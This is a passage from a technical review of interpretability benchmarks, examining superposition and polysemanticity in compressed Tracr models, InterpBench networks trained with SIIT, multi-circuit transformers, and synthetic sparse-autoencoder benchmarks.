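Their compression differs from the original by applying a ReLU after reading from the stream, so a layer receives ReLU(WᵀWx) instead of WᵀWx. The ReLU was meant to cancel small interference terms, as in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues say that interference requires this kind of nonlinear filtering, so the change should make superposition easier to achieve. It also prevents W from being multiplied into the frozen weights. The compressed network has an extra nonlinear step, as wide as the original residual stream,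 before each layer, so it isn't simply a narrower transformer.

The new ReLU has no bias, however, so it removes negative interference but leaves positive interference unchanged. The pentagon, for example, needs its negative bias to stop neighbouring features from reading 0.31. If the bias is zero and each feature must be read perfectly when it is on alone, no two directions may have a positive overlap. In N dimensions, at most 2N directions can meet that condition, arranged as N opposite pairs, so perfect recovery is possible only up to two features per dimension.

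To estimate the features, Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations after the final MLP in five trials, using 100 latents and a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1. They then calculated ψ, the number of effective features divided by the number of dimensions.

For the reversal model, ψ rose from about 0.3 at full width towards 1 as W compressed the residual stream. With further compression, F fell along with the number of dimensions, and the model's performance deteriorated and then collapsed. The sorting model behaved the same way, and ψ never exceeded 1 in either model.

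The rise in ψ up to 1 can come entirely from removing unused dimensions. The reversal model settled at about 12 effective features, so ψ is about 12/45, or 0.27, in a 45-dimensional stream. If F stays at 12 while the stream shrinks to 12 dimensions, ψ rises to 1 only because the denominator gets smaller.

The size of the SAE does not explain why ψ stopped at 1, because with 100 latents ψ could have reached 2.2 at 45 dimensions and 8.3 at 12. Still, an estimate of how many dimensions a layer uses, such as its effective rank, would have changed in much the same way, staying level until the stream became too narrow and then falling with N. The experiment doesn't show that the SAE would have detected extra features in these activations if there had been any. Bereska and colleagues could have checked this by applying the same SAE settings to a Tracr model with superposition built in. The tests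 on toy models are only a partial substitute, because their features were independent, unlike the values of a one-hot variable.

Bereska and colleagues also trained transformers with matching architectures from scratch. These controls ended up with the same numbers of effective features as the compiled models, 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. This is somewhat reassuring about Tracr, since compiling the algorithm into the network doesn't seem to have changed how many features it uses. But the features themselves could still differ, and a control with 45 dimensions doesn't need superposition to represent 12 features. Controls trained from scratch with, say, six or eight dimensions would be more informative. If those learned to reverse sequences, the limit at 12 would come from the compression method and not from the task.

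They might well be able to. A network can place five token values around a circle in two dimensions and identify the right one by choosing the largest of five linear readouts. The active value interferes with the other four readouts, but the correct one is still the largest. A network trained from scratch can adapt its later layers to this arrangement, but the frozen layers of a compiled model are built for inputs that are close to one-hot.

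### Are the features too dense for superposition?

Bereska and colleagues think the limit probably exists because algorithmic tasks use their features too densely. They did not test this explanation, as they neither measured nor varied feature density.

Individual features don't look dense enough to rule out superposition. If the five token values are equally common, each is on at 20% of positions, as is each of the five position features in full-length sequences. The toy model with five features and two dimensions already stored features in opposite pairs at that density, and the calculation for two independent features in one number shows that sharing is better at any density below one half.

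One-hot features are even easier to pack, because only one value of a variable is on at a time. For example, a variable with five values can use the directions (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) for the first two values, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) for the next two, and (0, 0, 1) for the last. When the first value is on, the five readings are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The other four values can also be read perfectly from the same three dimensions, and none of the five needs a bias. A model made up of such variables could shrink to three-fifths of its width without error.

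Interference alone therefore can't explain the limit. Either training failed to find arrangements like this, or it found them and ψ did not register them. Several features of the experiment could have made them hard to find:

- **The frozen attention heads amplify errors.** Tracr gives a score of 1 to the positions that a head should select and 0 to the others, then multiplies the scores by 100 by default. If interference raises one selected score by 0.02, that position gets e², or about 7.4, times as much attention as another selected position. This matters most for heads that count or average, like the first one in sort_unique, because they need equal attention on every selected position.
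- **The layer loss dominated.** Bereska and colleagues gave it 100 times the weight of the output loss, where Lindner and colleagues had weighted the two equally. The compressed model had to reproduce the compiled layers' outputs closely, even where a cruder version would have given the same answer.
- **Training was short.** It ended after at most 500 epochs, or as soon as the model reached 100% accuracy. A collapse at a given width could mean that training had not found a solution, even though one existed.
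- **Only perfect models qualified.** According to the paper's appendix, the measurements came from compressed models with perfect accuracy. The toy models could accept small errors in exchange for storing more features.

The form of the loss can matter as much as density. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that, in Braun and colleagues' network of 50 neurons for 100 ReLUs, the trained neurons mostly used the 50 strongest directions of the mixture that had leaked into the training targets, and mostly ignored the other 50. The network did this instead of computing in superposition, even though its inputs were sparse and it had fewer neurons than ReLUs to compute. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a version of the same network does compute in superposition when trained on the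 fourth power of the error instead of the square.

The power used in the loss might make a difference. Suppose a network can either drop one feature, with an error of 1, or spread the error over ten features, at 0.32 each. The squared errors add up to about 1 either way. The fourth powers add up to 1 if the network drops one feature but only 0.1 if it spreads the error, so spreading gives a much lower loss. Both groups that compressed Tracr models used a squared layer loss, so their results don't show what a different loss would have done.

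The density explanation is more convincing if density means the number of features active at once relative to the number of dimensions. If a compiled model has five variables, each with one active value at every position, then five features are always active. In a stream with 12 dimensions, the earlier estimate for evenly spread directions gives a squared error of about 5/12, or 0.42, per readout, compared with 0.1 in the example of a layer with 512 dimensions and 51 active features. Opposite pairs can avoid interference between the values of one variable, but they don't reduce interference between different variables, which would still need separate dimensions.

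Researchers could test this version by recompiling the same programs with a larger vocabulary. With 50 possible tokens instead of five, each token feature would be on at only 2% of positions. The model would have many more features, but the same number would be active at once. If density limits superposition, such models should compress to a ψ above 1. If they don't, the frozen weights or the training method would be a better explanation.

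### Why one result shows overlap and the other doesn't

At first sight the two compression experiments disagree. Lindner and colleagues describe superposition in frac_prevs, while Bereska and colleagues found that reversal and sorting resist it. But almost everything about the experiments differs:

| | frac_prevs | sort_unique | Reversal and sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Lindner and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Bereska and colleagues |
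| What a layer reads | WᵀWx | WᵀWx | ReLU(WᵀWx) |
| Output loss : layer loss | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.01 : 1 |
| Evidence | WᵀW at eight dimensions | Accuracy and similarity of layer outputs | ψ, estimated with an SAE |
| Result | Positions overlap, three letters dropped | Near-perfect accuracy, similarity about 0.8 | ψ no higher than 1 |

The programs differ in how much information they can discard. frac_prevs can treat "a", "b" and "c" as the same token, but reversal has to reproduce every token exactly, and sorting has to distinguish all five values. Reversal and sorting can therefore discard less, and if W can't drop features, it has to overlap them or fail.

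The measures differ even more, since a layer whose WᵀW shows plenty of overlap can still have a ψ below 1.

An idealised version of frac_prevs illustrates this. Suppose there are five equally common positions and four equally common letters, the model has dropped three of the letters, and the start marker is rare enough to ignore. Nine features remain. The constant is always on, with strength 1. Each position is on a fifth of the time. The token "x", is_x and the output each have an average strength of 0.25. A perfect SAE, with one latent per feature, would give the constant 36% of the total activation, each position 7%, and each of the other three 9%. F would then be 7.2.

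In eight dimensions, ψ would be 0.90, so the layer would count as having no superposition even though it would have nine features and overlapping position directions. If the same nine features remained in six dimensions, ψ would be 1.2. If the SAE used one latent for both the token "x" and is_x, which are always on together by the final layer, F would be about 6.4 and ψ would be 1.06. So frac_prevs might just cross the threshold at six dimensions, depending on what the SAE learned, but nobody appears to have measured this.

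The two findings are therefore compatible. Features do overlap in frac_prevs, but mostly with features that they exclude or duplicate, and there is little more than one feature per dimension by any reasonable count. The reversal and sorting models may have similar overlaps that ψ doesn't detect. There is no evidence in either case that many independent features share a few dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis claims they do in language models, where this sharing makes features hard to separate.

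### Compression on a larger scale

These conclusions rest on four programs. Lindner and colleagues presented their compression as a case study. In an online discussion of Tracr's release, one of its developers said the team had barely had time for the superposition experiments, and that they wouldn't prioritise further work on Tracr until they saw researchers using it. Bereska and colleagues call their result preliminary.

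Baker compressed far more programs, about 150,000, but did not measure superposition in them. The thesis describes a typical WᵀW as approximately the identity. This can't be exactly true at half the original width, which Baker used in the tests described, because the rank of WᵀW is then at most half its size. The description could fit a W that dropped many axes the program didn't need, which would leave zeros on the diagonal and involve no superposition. It could also fit a W that kept every axis at full length and spread the overlap evenly, with two features per dimension. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, the typical overlap would then be only about 0.14, which could easily be mistaken for noise in a picture of the matrix.

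The random programs also make it hard to draw conclusions from successful compression. Baker notes that many of them gave the same output for every input. Such a program is easy to compress however its features are arranged, because it needs almost none of them.

Baker's thesis offers limited evidence on whether compression makes a model harder to interpret. Baker trained networks to read a model's weights and predict the program it implements, one token of code at a time. The networks predicted 73% of tokens correctly for uncompressed models, 66% for compressed models, and 60% for models of the compressed design in which Baker had trained all the weights to imitate a compiled model. Superposition may have caused the decline, but Baker also had fewer examples of the compressed models and fewer still of the fully trained ones, and the networks that read compressed models overfitted badly.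 Baker suspected that random variation in the learned W had made each example unique and therefore easy to memorise, which could happen without any superposition.

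## Do networks trained to follow a planted circuit become polysemantic?

Nobody appears to have measured whether networks trained to follow a planted circuit become polysemantic. A compressed Tracr model keeps its compiled MLP weights, so its neurons are unlikely to become polysemantic. Researchers can instead train a network from random weights to follow a chosen circuit, which lets gradient descent determine what each neuron does. They have released dozens of such networks and called them realistic, but they did not examine neurons or features when they tested for realism.

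### Swapping activations between inputs

The training method relies on interchange interventions, which use two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the source and save one component's activations, then run it on the base with those activations in place of the component's own. If the component holds one of the algorithm's variables, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if only that variable took its source value.

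Suppose a program adds three numbers by calculating a + b and then adding c. The base input 1, 2, 3 gives 6, and the source input 5, 0, 9 gives 14. If the base run uses the source's value of a + b, the result is 5 + 3 = 8, which neither input gives. A network whose second MLP is supposed to hold a + b must also output 8 when the same swap is made in that MLP.

Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training objective, Interchange Intervention Training (IIT). They map each step of the program to a component of the network, make the same swap in both, and penalise any difference between the outputs. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that IIT never intervenes on components outside the map. Two spare attention heads could add x and −x to the output, for instance, and cancel in every swap that IIT makes. Spare components can also end up doing part of the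 calculation. Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) therefore combines three losses:

- The behaviour loss compares the network's ordinary output with the correct answer.
- The interchange loss, taken from IIT, compares the network with the program after the same swap.
- The strictness loss swaps the activations of a component outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the base input's correct answer.

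All three act on whole attention heads and whole MLPs. An MLP satisfies them as long as its output carries the right variable, whether one neuron computes that variable or fifty neurons each contribute a little while also responding to other things. SIIT therefore neither requires nor prevents polysemantic neurons.

### The 86 InterpBench networks

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers trained with SIIT. For 85 of them, the planted circuit comes from a program compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from an existing set called TracrBench. The last transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

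The networks are small. Those based on Tracr programs have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the compiled models, so that some heads can stay outside the circuit. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, and the MLP is four times as wide as the stream. The IOI network has six layers and a 64-dimensional stream. Each network performs a single task, and many tasks apply one fixed function to every token, such as cubing a number or checking whether it is prime.

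SIIT kept the calculation inside the planned components. In the 16 main Tracr-based networks and the IOI network, swapping the activations of a component outside the circuit changed the output on at most 9% of inputs, and usually on none. In networks trained with IIT alone, such swaps often had large effects.

Setting the same components to zero had a larger effect. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the answer on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues note that the strictness loss lets a component outside the circuit add something to the output as long as it adds the same thing on every input. This could be a problem when calculating ψ for these networks, because a large constant offset in the activations left most latents dead in the SAEs for AlphaFold3. Subtracting the average activation first would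 be a sensible precaution.

### What the realism tests compared

Gupta and colleagues tested realism in two ways. They first compared the weights in the first MLP's output matrix across networks for the frac_prevs task. They made a histogram of these weights for the compiled model, networks trained with SIIT and IIT, and an ordinarily trained control. Then they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the histograms, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

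The second test used ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits. ACDC discards parts of a network if removing them changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. For a range of thresholds, the researchers replaced the activations of every discarded component with their averages and measured the network's accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies with the control's.

| Network compared with the control | KL divergence of weights, one task | Correlation of accuracies, average of five tasks |
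|---|---|---|
| Compiled Tracr model | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By both measures, the trained networks are much closer to the control than the compiled model is. The IIT networks look closer than the SIIT networks, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support any substantial claim.

Neither test measures polysemanticity or superposition. A histogram shows which values a matrix contains but not where they are. Suppose two features feed into two neurons through a matrix with two 1s and two 0s. If the 1s are on the diagonal, each neuron receives one feature. If they are in the same row, one neuron receives both features and the other receives nothing. The histograms are identical, so the KL divergence is 0. Randomly shuffling all the entries of a trained matrix would ruin the network but leave the histogram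 unchanged. The test establishes only that a compiled matrix is mostly zeros, which limits how much it can mix features, and that SIIT removes this limit.

The ACDC test depends only on what whole components output. Consider an MLP that passes on two non-negative features, A and B. One version has a neuron for each feature. In another, the first neuron holds A + B and the second holds B, and the output weights subtract the second from the first to recover A. That A + B neuron is polysemantic, but both versions have the same output on every input, so every accuracy in the test would be the same. Superposition in the residual stream could affect the test indirectly, through interference between components, but a correlation of 0.80 does not measure how much superposition there is. Accuracy also tends to fall in any network as ACDC removes more of it, so some positive correlation is almost inevitable,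 and the compiled model's 0.57 is a more useful reference point than 0.

For these comparisons, the researchers trained SIIT networks and controls with the compiled models' architectures so that all the networks had equal numbers of components. The results therefore come from close relatives of the released networks, not from the released networks themselves.

Other results in the paper suggest differences that the two tests did not detect. The gradients of the SIIT networks were very small, possibly because they were trained until they passed every swap in the validation data. The planted IOI circuit is also far more concentrated than the one in GPT-2 small. Swapping the activations of one component changed the answer on an average of 2.8% of inputs for GPT-2's circuit, compared with a median of 99% for the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread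 out or more redundant. Redundancy is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The strictness loss discourages redundancy between components, but not between the neurons of one MLP.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) later repeated the claim of realism in a broad form, describing the networks' weight distributions and activations as close to those of naturally trained transformers. The histograms support the claim about weights, but the only evidence for the claim about activations is indirect and comes from ACDC.

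### Whether one task provides too few features

Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their evaluation because networks with one task have "too few features to show superposition". They argued this from the networks' design and did not measure it, but it is plausible for most of the collection. It is even more plausible for the SIIT networks that Sun and Toneva trained to recognise permutations of the numbers 1 to 10. Ten token values and ten positions need only 20 perpendicular directions, and the residual streams of these networks had between 32 and 2,048 dimensions.

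The IOI network may be an exception. It has to distinguish all the names that can appear in its sentences, and its last step raises the scores of every name except the repeated one. If the training sentences use more than 64 names, the names' directions can't all be perpendicular in its 64-dimensional stream. The overlap might do little harm, because only one name occurs at any position. But by a simple count, the layer would still represent more features than it has dimensions.

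The argument also doesn't cover polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that these can arise by chance even in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports signs that training can produce polysemanticity that a network doesn't need. An InterpBench network could therefore have no superposition and still have many polysemantic neurons.

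Gupta and colleagues defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple network will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. Lindner and colleagues similarly view compiled models as a minimum bar for methods. This argument justifies rejecting methods that fail, but not trusting those that pass.

Even rejecting a method because it fails on the benchmark is only justified if the benchmark is easier than a language model in every way that matters to the method. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, performed worst of the five methods tested on InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues think the networks' tiny gradients may be partly why. If so, the failure may be due to how they trained the benchmark networks, and the method might do better on an ordinary network.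 A variant that averages gradients along a path between two inputs was not affected, and did about as well as ACDC. A lack of superposition is less of a reason to doubt such a rejection, since it should only make a method's job easier.

### Running several circuits through the same MLP

One way to get more features is to give the network more tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, used SIIT to train transformers in which several planted circuits pass through the same MLP. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons in a network whose circuits are known. They wanted polysemanticity to arise from training, so they did not force the circuits onto the same few neurons.

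They started by reviewing the InterpBench tasks that were public at the time. Some did not work as intended, they found, and others were pure memorisation. They adapted two of the five tasks they considered most robust, removing repeats and extracting unique tokens, and added two about brackets:

| Task | What the network works out at each position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parentheses balancer | Whether the string so far is balanced | "( )" is balanced at the end |
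| Left greater | Whether there are more "(" than ")" | true for "(" |
| Duplicate remover | Whether to blank out a token because it repeats the one before | "a a b c c a" becomes "a – b c – a" |
| Unique extractor | Whether to blank out a token because it has appeared before | "a a b c c a" becomes "a – b c – –" |

For each task, they designed a circuit by hand and checked that SIIT could train it into a transformer by itself. The balancer's circuit, for example, adds 1 for every "(" and subtracts 1 for every ")". A string is balanced if this running total, which they call the elevation, stays at or above zero and ends at zero. Random strings are almost never balanced, so a network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "no". To prevent this, they built a training set with many balanced strings and many that failed just one of the two conditions.

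To combine tasks, they started every input with a token that identifies the task, and assigned a spare attention head to read it. The circuits share MLPs but not attention heads. Each dimension of the combined network is as large as the most demanding task needs, not the sum of what all the tasks need, so the space available per task shrinks as tasks are added.

Swaps between inputs from different tasks could give a circuit tokens that its task doesn't use, because the tasks have different vocabularies. In Anders and Garriga-Alonso's example, tokens 2 and 3 stand for "(" and ")" in one task and for "a" and "b" in the other, which also has a token 4 for "c". If a swap makes the bracket circuit process a string containing token 4, the program has no rule for that token. They replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary.

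Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed SIIT itself. Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, because a single update with the combined loss worked worse. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that the cause was the optimiser, Adam, which by default keeps a running average of squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 steps. When they shortened this average to about ten steps, a single update was enough for the networks to converge. They also lowered the learning rate gradually during training and gave the interchange loss two and a half times the weight of each of the other two, because matching the circuit is the hardest part.

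The strictness loss also changed. It had swapped one spare component at a time. Suppose two spare heads hold copies of a value in the circuit, and a later MLP uses whichever value most of the copies hold. Changing any single copy has no effect, so the extra copies don't raise the loss. The new version includes each spare component in the swap with 50% probability, so it swaps any pair together a quarter of the time. Gupta and colleagues adopted the single update, the falling learning rate and the new sampling for the 69 networks they later added to InterpBench.

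Anders and Garriga-Alonso released their trained networks and code, and described the networks as "hopefully polysemantic". They planned to train SAEs on these networks and look for polysemanticity, but ran out of time.

### Reasons to expect shared neurons

There are no measurements of these networks, so this is inference. The main reason to expect neurons to be shared between tasks is that each input belongs to only one task. A neuron can therefore represent feature A in the first task and feature B in the second without ever having to represent both at once. Later layers have to distinguish the two, which they can do using information from the head that reads the task token.

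This can work without any error. For example, a neuron could output 1 when feature A is on in task 1 or feature B is on in task 2, and add that 1 to the readings of both features. The task signal would then subtract 1 from the reading of B during task 1 and from the reading of A during task 2. After a ReLU, both readings are correct on every input. If there are four tasks, ten neurons plus four numbers for the task signal could represent 40 on/off features in 14 dimensions. Adding tasks also makes features sparser. A feature that is on at 20% of positions in its own task is on at only 5% of positions across four equally common tasks.

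Some sharing would also happen by chance. If each of 40 features settled on one of 256 neurons at random, about three pairs would share a neuron (40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs, divided by 256). In the main experiments on incidental polysemanticity, only one feature was on at a time, so this sharing did not harm the network's performance. Much the same applies to features from different tasks.

### Reasons to expect separate neurons

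The simplest objection is that the network may not need to share neurons or dimensions between features. Anders and Garriga-Alonso themselves write that superposition requires either many tasks or a narrow residual stream. Suppose a network has the dimensions of the InterpBench IOI model, with a 64-dimensional stream and an MLP of 256 neurons, four times as wide. If each task contributes ten features, the features would outnumber the stream's dimensions at seven tasks and the neurons at 26. With four tasks, each feature could have its own neuron, and most neurons would be left over.

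Some evidence also suggests that networks separate different operations without being trained to separate them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation, like a task token. They then froze the weights and learned a mask for each operation that kept only the weights needed for it. The masks shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. When a feedforward network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even if the extra input specified multiplication.

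This evidence is indirect. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it had used every addition weight, the overlap would have been only 26% (1/3.8) of all the weights in use. Csordás and colleagues also warn that two functions can share a neuron without sharing weights, because each can reach it through different connections. The neuron would then be polysemantic even if the masks hardly overlapped. In another experiment, their networks performed the same addition on two separate pairs of inputs and used mostly separate weights for each pair. They conclude that sharing depends more on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are. The tasks in the multi-circuit networks do share input tokens, which would favour sharing in the early layers.

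SIIT itself may train the network to keep the circuits separate. According to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, the reference program runs every circuit on every input, whatever the task token, and uses the token only to choose the final output. Suppose the base input comes from a bracket task, and the shared MLP's activations are replaced with those from a letter task. The correct output then depends on the value that the bracket circuit would have computed from the letters. The network can match that output only if its MLP computed the bracket variable while processing the letter task.

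The interchange loss therefore trains the MLP to compute the variables of all its circuits on every input, including those the current task doesn't need. With two equally common tasks and random pairs of inputs, half of all swaps are between inputs from different tasks. As a result, features of different tasks are active together inside the MLP, even though each input has only one task, and putting two of them on one neuron would cause interference. Swapping only between inputs from the same task would remove this pressure, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso rejected that option because the head that reads the task token would then never learn its role from swaps.

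Superposition seems unlikely in the MLPs of networks with at most four tasks, unless they are very narrow. Some neurons will probably still be polysemantic, either by chance or because they mix features that a later layer can separate. Where measurement is possible, it is better than relying on these arguments, because the apparent superposition in Braun and colleagues' network came from a mixture in the training targets.

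### Measuring the neurons

The tasks in these networks are related, which complicates measuring polysemanticity. The balancer and the left-greater task both depend on the elevation, so a neuron active in both may be tracking that one quantity. Pairing a bracket task with a letter task would be a better test.

The second is that tasks share token numbers. A neuron that detects token 2 fires for "(" in one task and for "a" in the other, so it looks like it responds to two unrelated things. Ait Hou and Hwa describe the same problem for "bank" in ordinary text. Their comparison is also possible here, unlike in most benchmarks, because the same token means different things in different tasks.

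*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that researchers can measure polysemanticity against a known reference. It presents language models in which exactly K neurons of an MLP fire at a time, and reports that when a dense MLP was trained to imitate one of these sparse MLPs, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. The reference was a set of learned neurons, not a planted algorithm. A dense layer in a language model also has far more to represent than one trained on four small tasks, so the figure can't be used to estimate polysemanticity in the multi-circuit networks.

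Nobody seems to have measured this in the InterpBench or multi-circuit networks, although researchers have used InterpBench and its training method for other purposes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a retrained IOI network to score methods on how much of a known circuit they find. The retraining took 70 hours on one H100 processor. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench tasks to test whether such methods recover the right mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the collection. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. If training a single circuit fails this often, training dozens into one network to create superposition could be difficult.

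Anders and Garriga-Alonso also raise a problem with the SAE test they had planned. If an SAE trained on one of their networks doesn't find the expected features, the SAE may have missed them, or they may be absent because SIIT did not plant the circuit as intended.

Swaps can help separate these explanations. If swapping the whole MLP's output doesn't have the effect that the program predicts, the training failed. If it does, the output carries the planned variable, but the variable may not correspond to a single direction. Researchers could train a linear probe to find a candidate direction and then swap only the activation along it. If this has the predicted effect and no SAE latent points in that direction, the SAE has missed a real feature. If the full swap works but swapping along any single direction doesn't, the network may represent the variable in several dimensions, in which case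 neither the SAE nor the training has necessarily failed.

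## Can a benchmark be built with a chosen amount of superposition?

Researchers can set the amount of superposition by hand rather than rely on training to produce it. The simplest way, which needs no network, is to choose more directions than dimensions, add up a few of the directions at a time, and treat each sum as a layer's activations. The features are then known, but there is no circuit. Building a network that also computes with overlapping features has been harder, and one well-known attempt did not do what it seemed to do.

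### Activations without a network

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, released a much larger benchmark for testing SAEs, with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Their program makes each activation vector in four steps:

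1. It draws a random number for every feature and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold, which it sets to give the feature its intended density. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can stay on only if its parent is on, and at most one of a parent's four children can be on. "Dog" and "bird", for example, could both be children of "animal".
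3. It gives each active feature a strength, usually between 4 and 5, which also depends on the strength of its parent.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant offset.

A few features are common and most are rare. On average, 34 are active at once.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by finding each direction's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other direction and averaging these values. This average, ρ_mm, is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and about 0.15 in the standard benchmark. It is not very sensitive to the number of features. By their formula for random directions, going from 16,384 features to a million in the same 768 dimensions would raise ρ_mm only from 0.15 to about 0.18.

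ρ_mm also doesn't depend on how many features are active, which largely determines how much they interfere. By the earlier estimate for evenly spread directions, in which a linear readout's error is roughly the number of active features per dimension, three sets of synthetic data rank quite differently from how they rank by features per dimension. The third comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also tested SAEs on synthetic activations.

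| Synthetic data | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Active at once | Active features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 2 | 36 | 0.14 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 | 0.04 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 0.20 |

The data from Marks and colleagues have a tenth as many features per dimension as SynthSAEBench but about three times as much interference. Choosing an amount of superposition therefore requires setting at least these two quantities.

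### How closely the data resemble a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have about the same ρ_mm as the benchmark if it represented a billion features. Their formula gives about 0.13 for a billion random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the comparison is roughly right. But they assumed the figure of a billion, which would mean more than 400,000 features per dimension, compared with 21 in the benchmark. They acknowledge that they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the level of superposition, because nobody knows the true values for a language model.

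SAEs behave on the synthetic data much as they did in earlier work on language models, in two respects. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, reconstruct the activations poorly, but their latents match the true features best. Linear probes trained on labelled examples detect features better than any SAE latent does. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, and the best SAEs reached about 0.88.

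This is good evidence that the benchmark is useful for comparing SAEs, but weak evidence that its amount of superposition is realistic. The broad ranking of SAE types hardly changed when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the feature densities and the depth of the hierarchy, so we can't use the ranking to tell which settings are realistic.

Random directions may also be too evenly spread to match those in trained models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) calculated how much interference remains in a set of directions under the best possible linear readout, and divided it by the lowest value possible for a set of the same size. Random directions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The ratios for 40 matrices from trained models, 24 of them SAE decoders, ranged from 1.006 to 1.20. SAEs trained on a model with random weights had ratios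 of at most 1.007, so most of the excess probably reflects something the models had learned. The excess is small in most cases, but a benchmark with random directions leaves it out.

### More superposition, better reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the amount of superposition by keeping the number of features fixed and changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The number of features per dimension therefore ranged from 64 down to 11. They trained five types of SAE at each setting. Four of the five explained less of the variance in the activations when there was more superposition, as one would expect.

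Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time. They pick the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. As superposition increased, their reconstructions improved, but their directions matched the true features less well and their latents became worse at detecting features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs were exploiting the accidental overlaps between features, which they call superposition noise.

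By a simple calculation, the best match among 4,096 random directions accounts for about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about 1% in 1,536. An SAE that keeps looking for the best match to whatever is left of the vector can therefore reconstruct a lot in a narrow layer without finding any true features.

The synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar gap between reconstruction and recovery in other SAEs. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only three of the 3,200 features. The features could therefore be recovered despite superposition, at least when they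 were equally common.

These results matter for ψ because they show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without its latents being reliable estimates of the features. ψ also can't exceed 5.3 in 768 dimensions if the SAE has 4,096 latents, the size Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for their benchmark, although the data contain 21 features per dimension. Calculating ψ on synthetic activations like these would directly test how far it undercounts features.

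### Nothing to explain but the features

The drawback of this control is that no network computes or uses the activations. There are no attention heads or MLPs, so researchers can't test methods for finding circuits. There is also no output, so they can't change a feature and observe the effect.

Using synthetic data limits even tests of SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether six common measures of SAE quality agree with the true features, but two of them could not be tested. One uses a language model to describe the text that activates each latent, and the synthetic data contain no text. The other checks whether changing latents inside a language model changes its answers, and the benchmark has no language model.

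### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

A more ambitious benchmark would be a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. This is called computation in superposition, and it is harder than storing features in superposition because the network must also apply a nonlinear function to each feature. One candidate was the compressed-computation model from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025), which has 50 neurons and was trained to compute 100 ReLU functions.

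The model's inputs are mostly zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. The model writes each input along a fixed random direction in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The MLP reads from the stream and adds to it, and the model then reads each output along the same direction as the matching input. The model is trained to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. The residual stream already carries xᵢ, so the MLP apparently only has to supply the 100 ReLUs.

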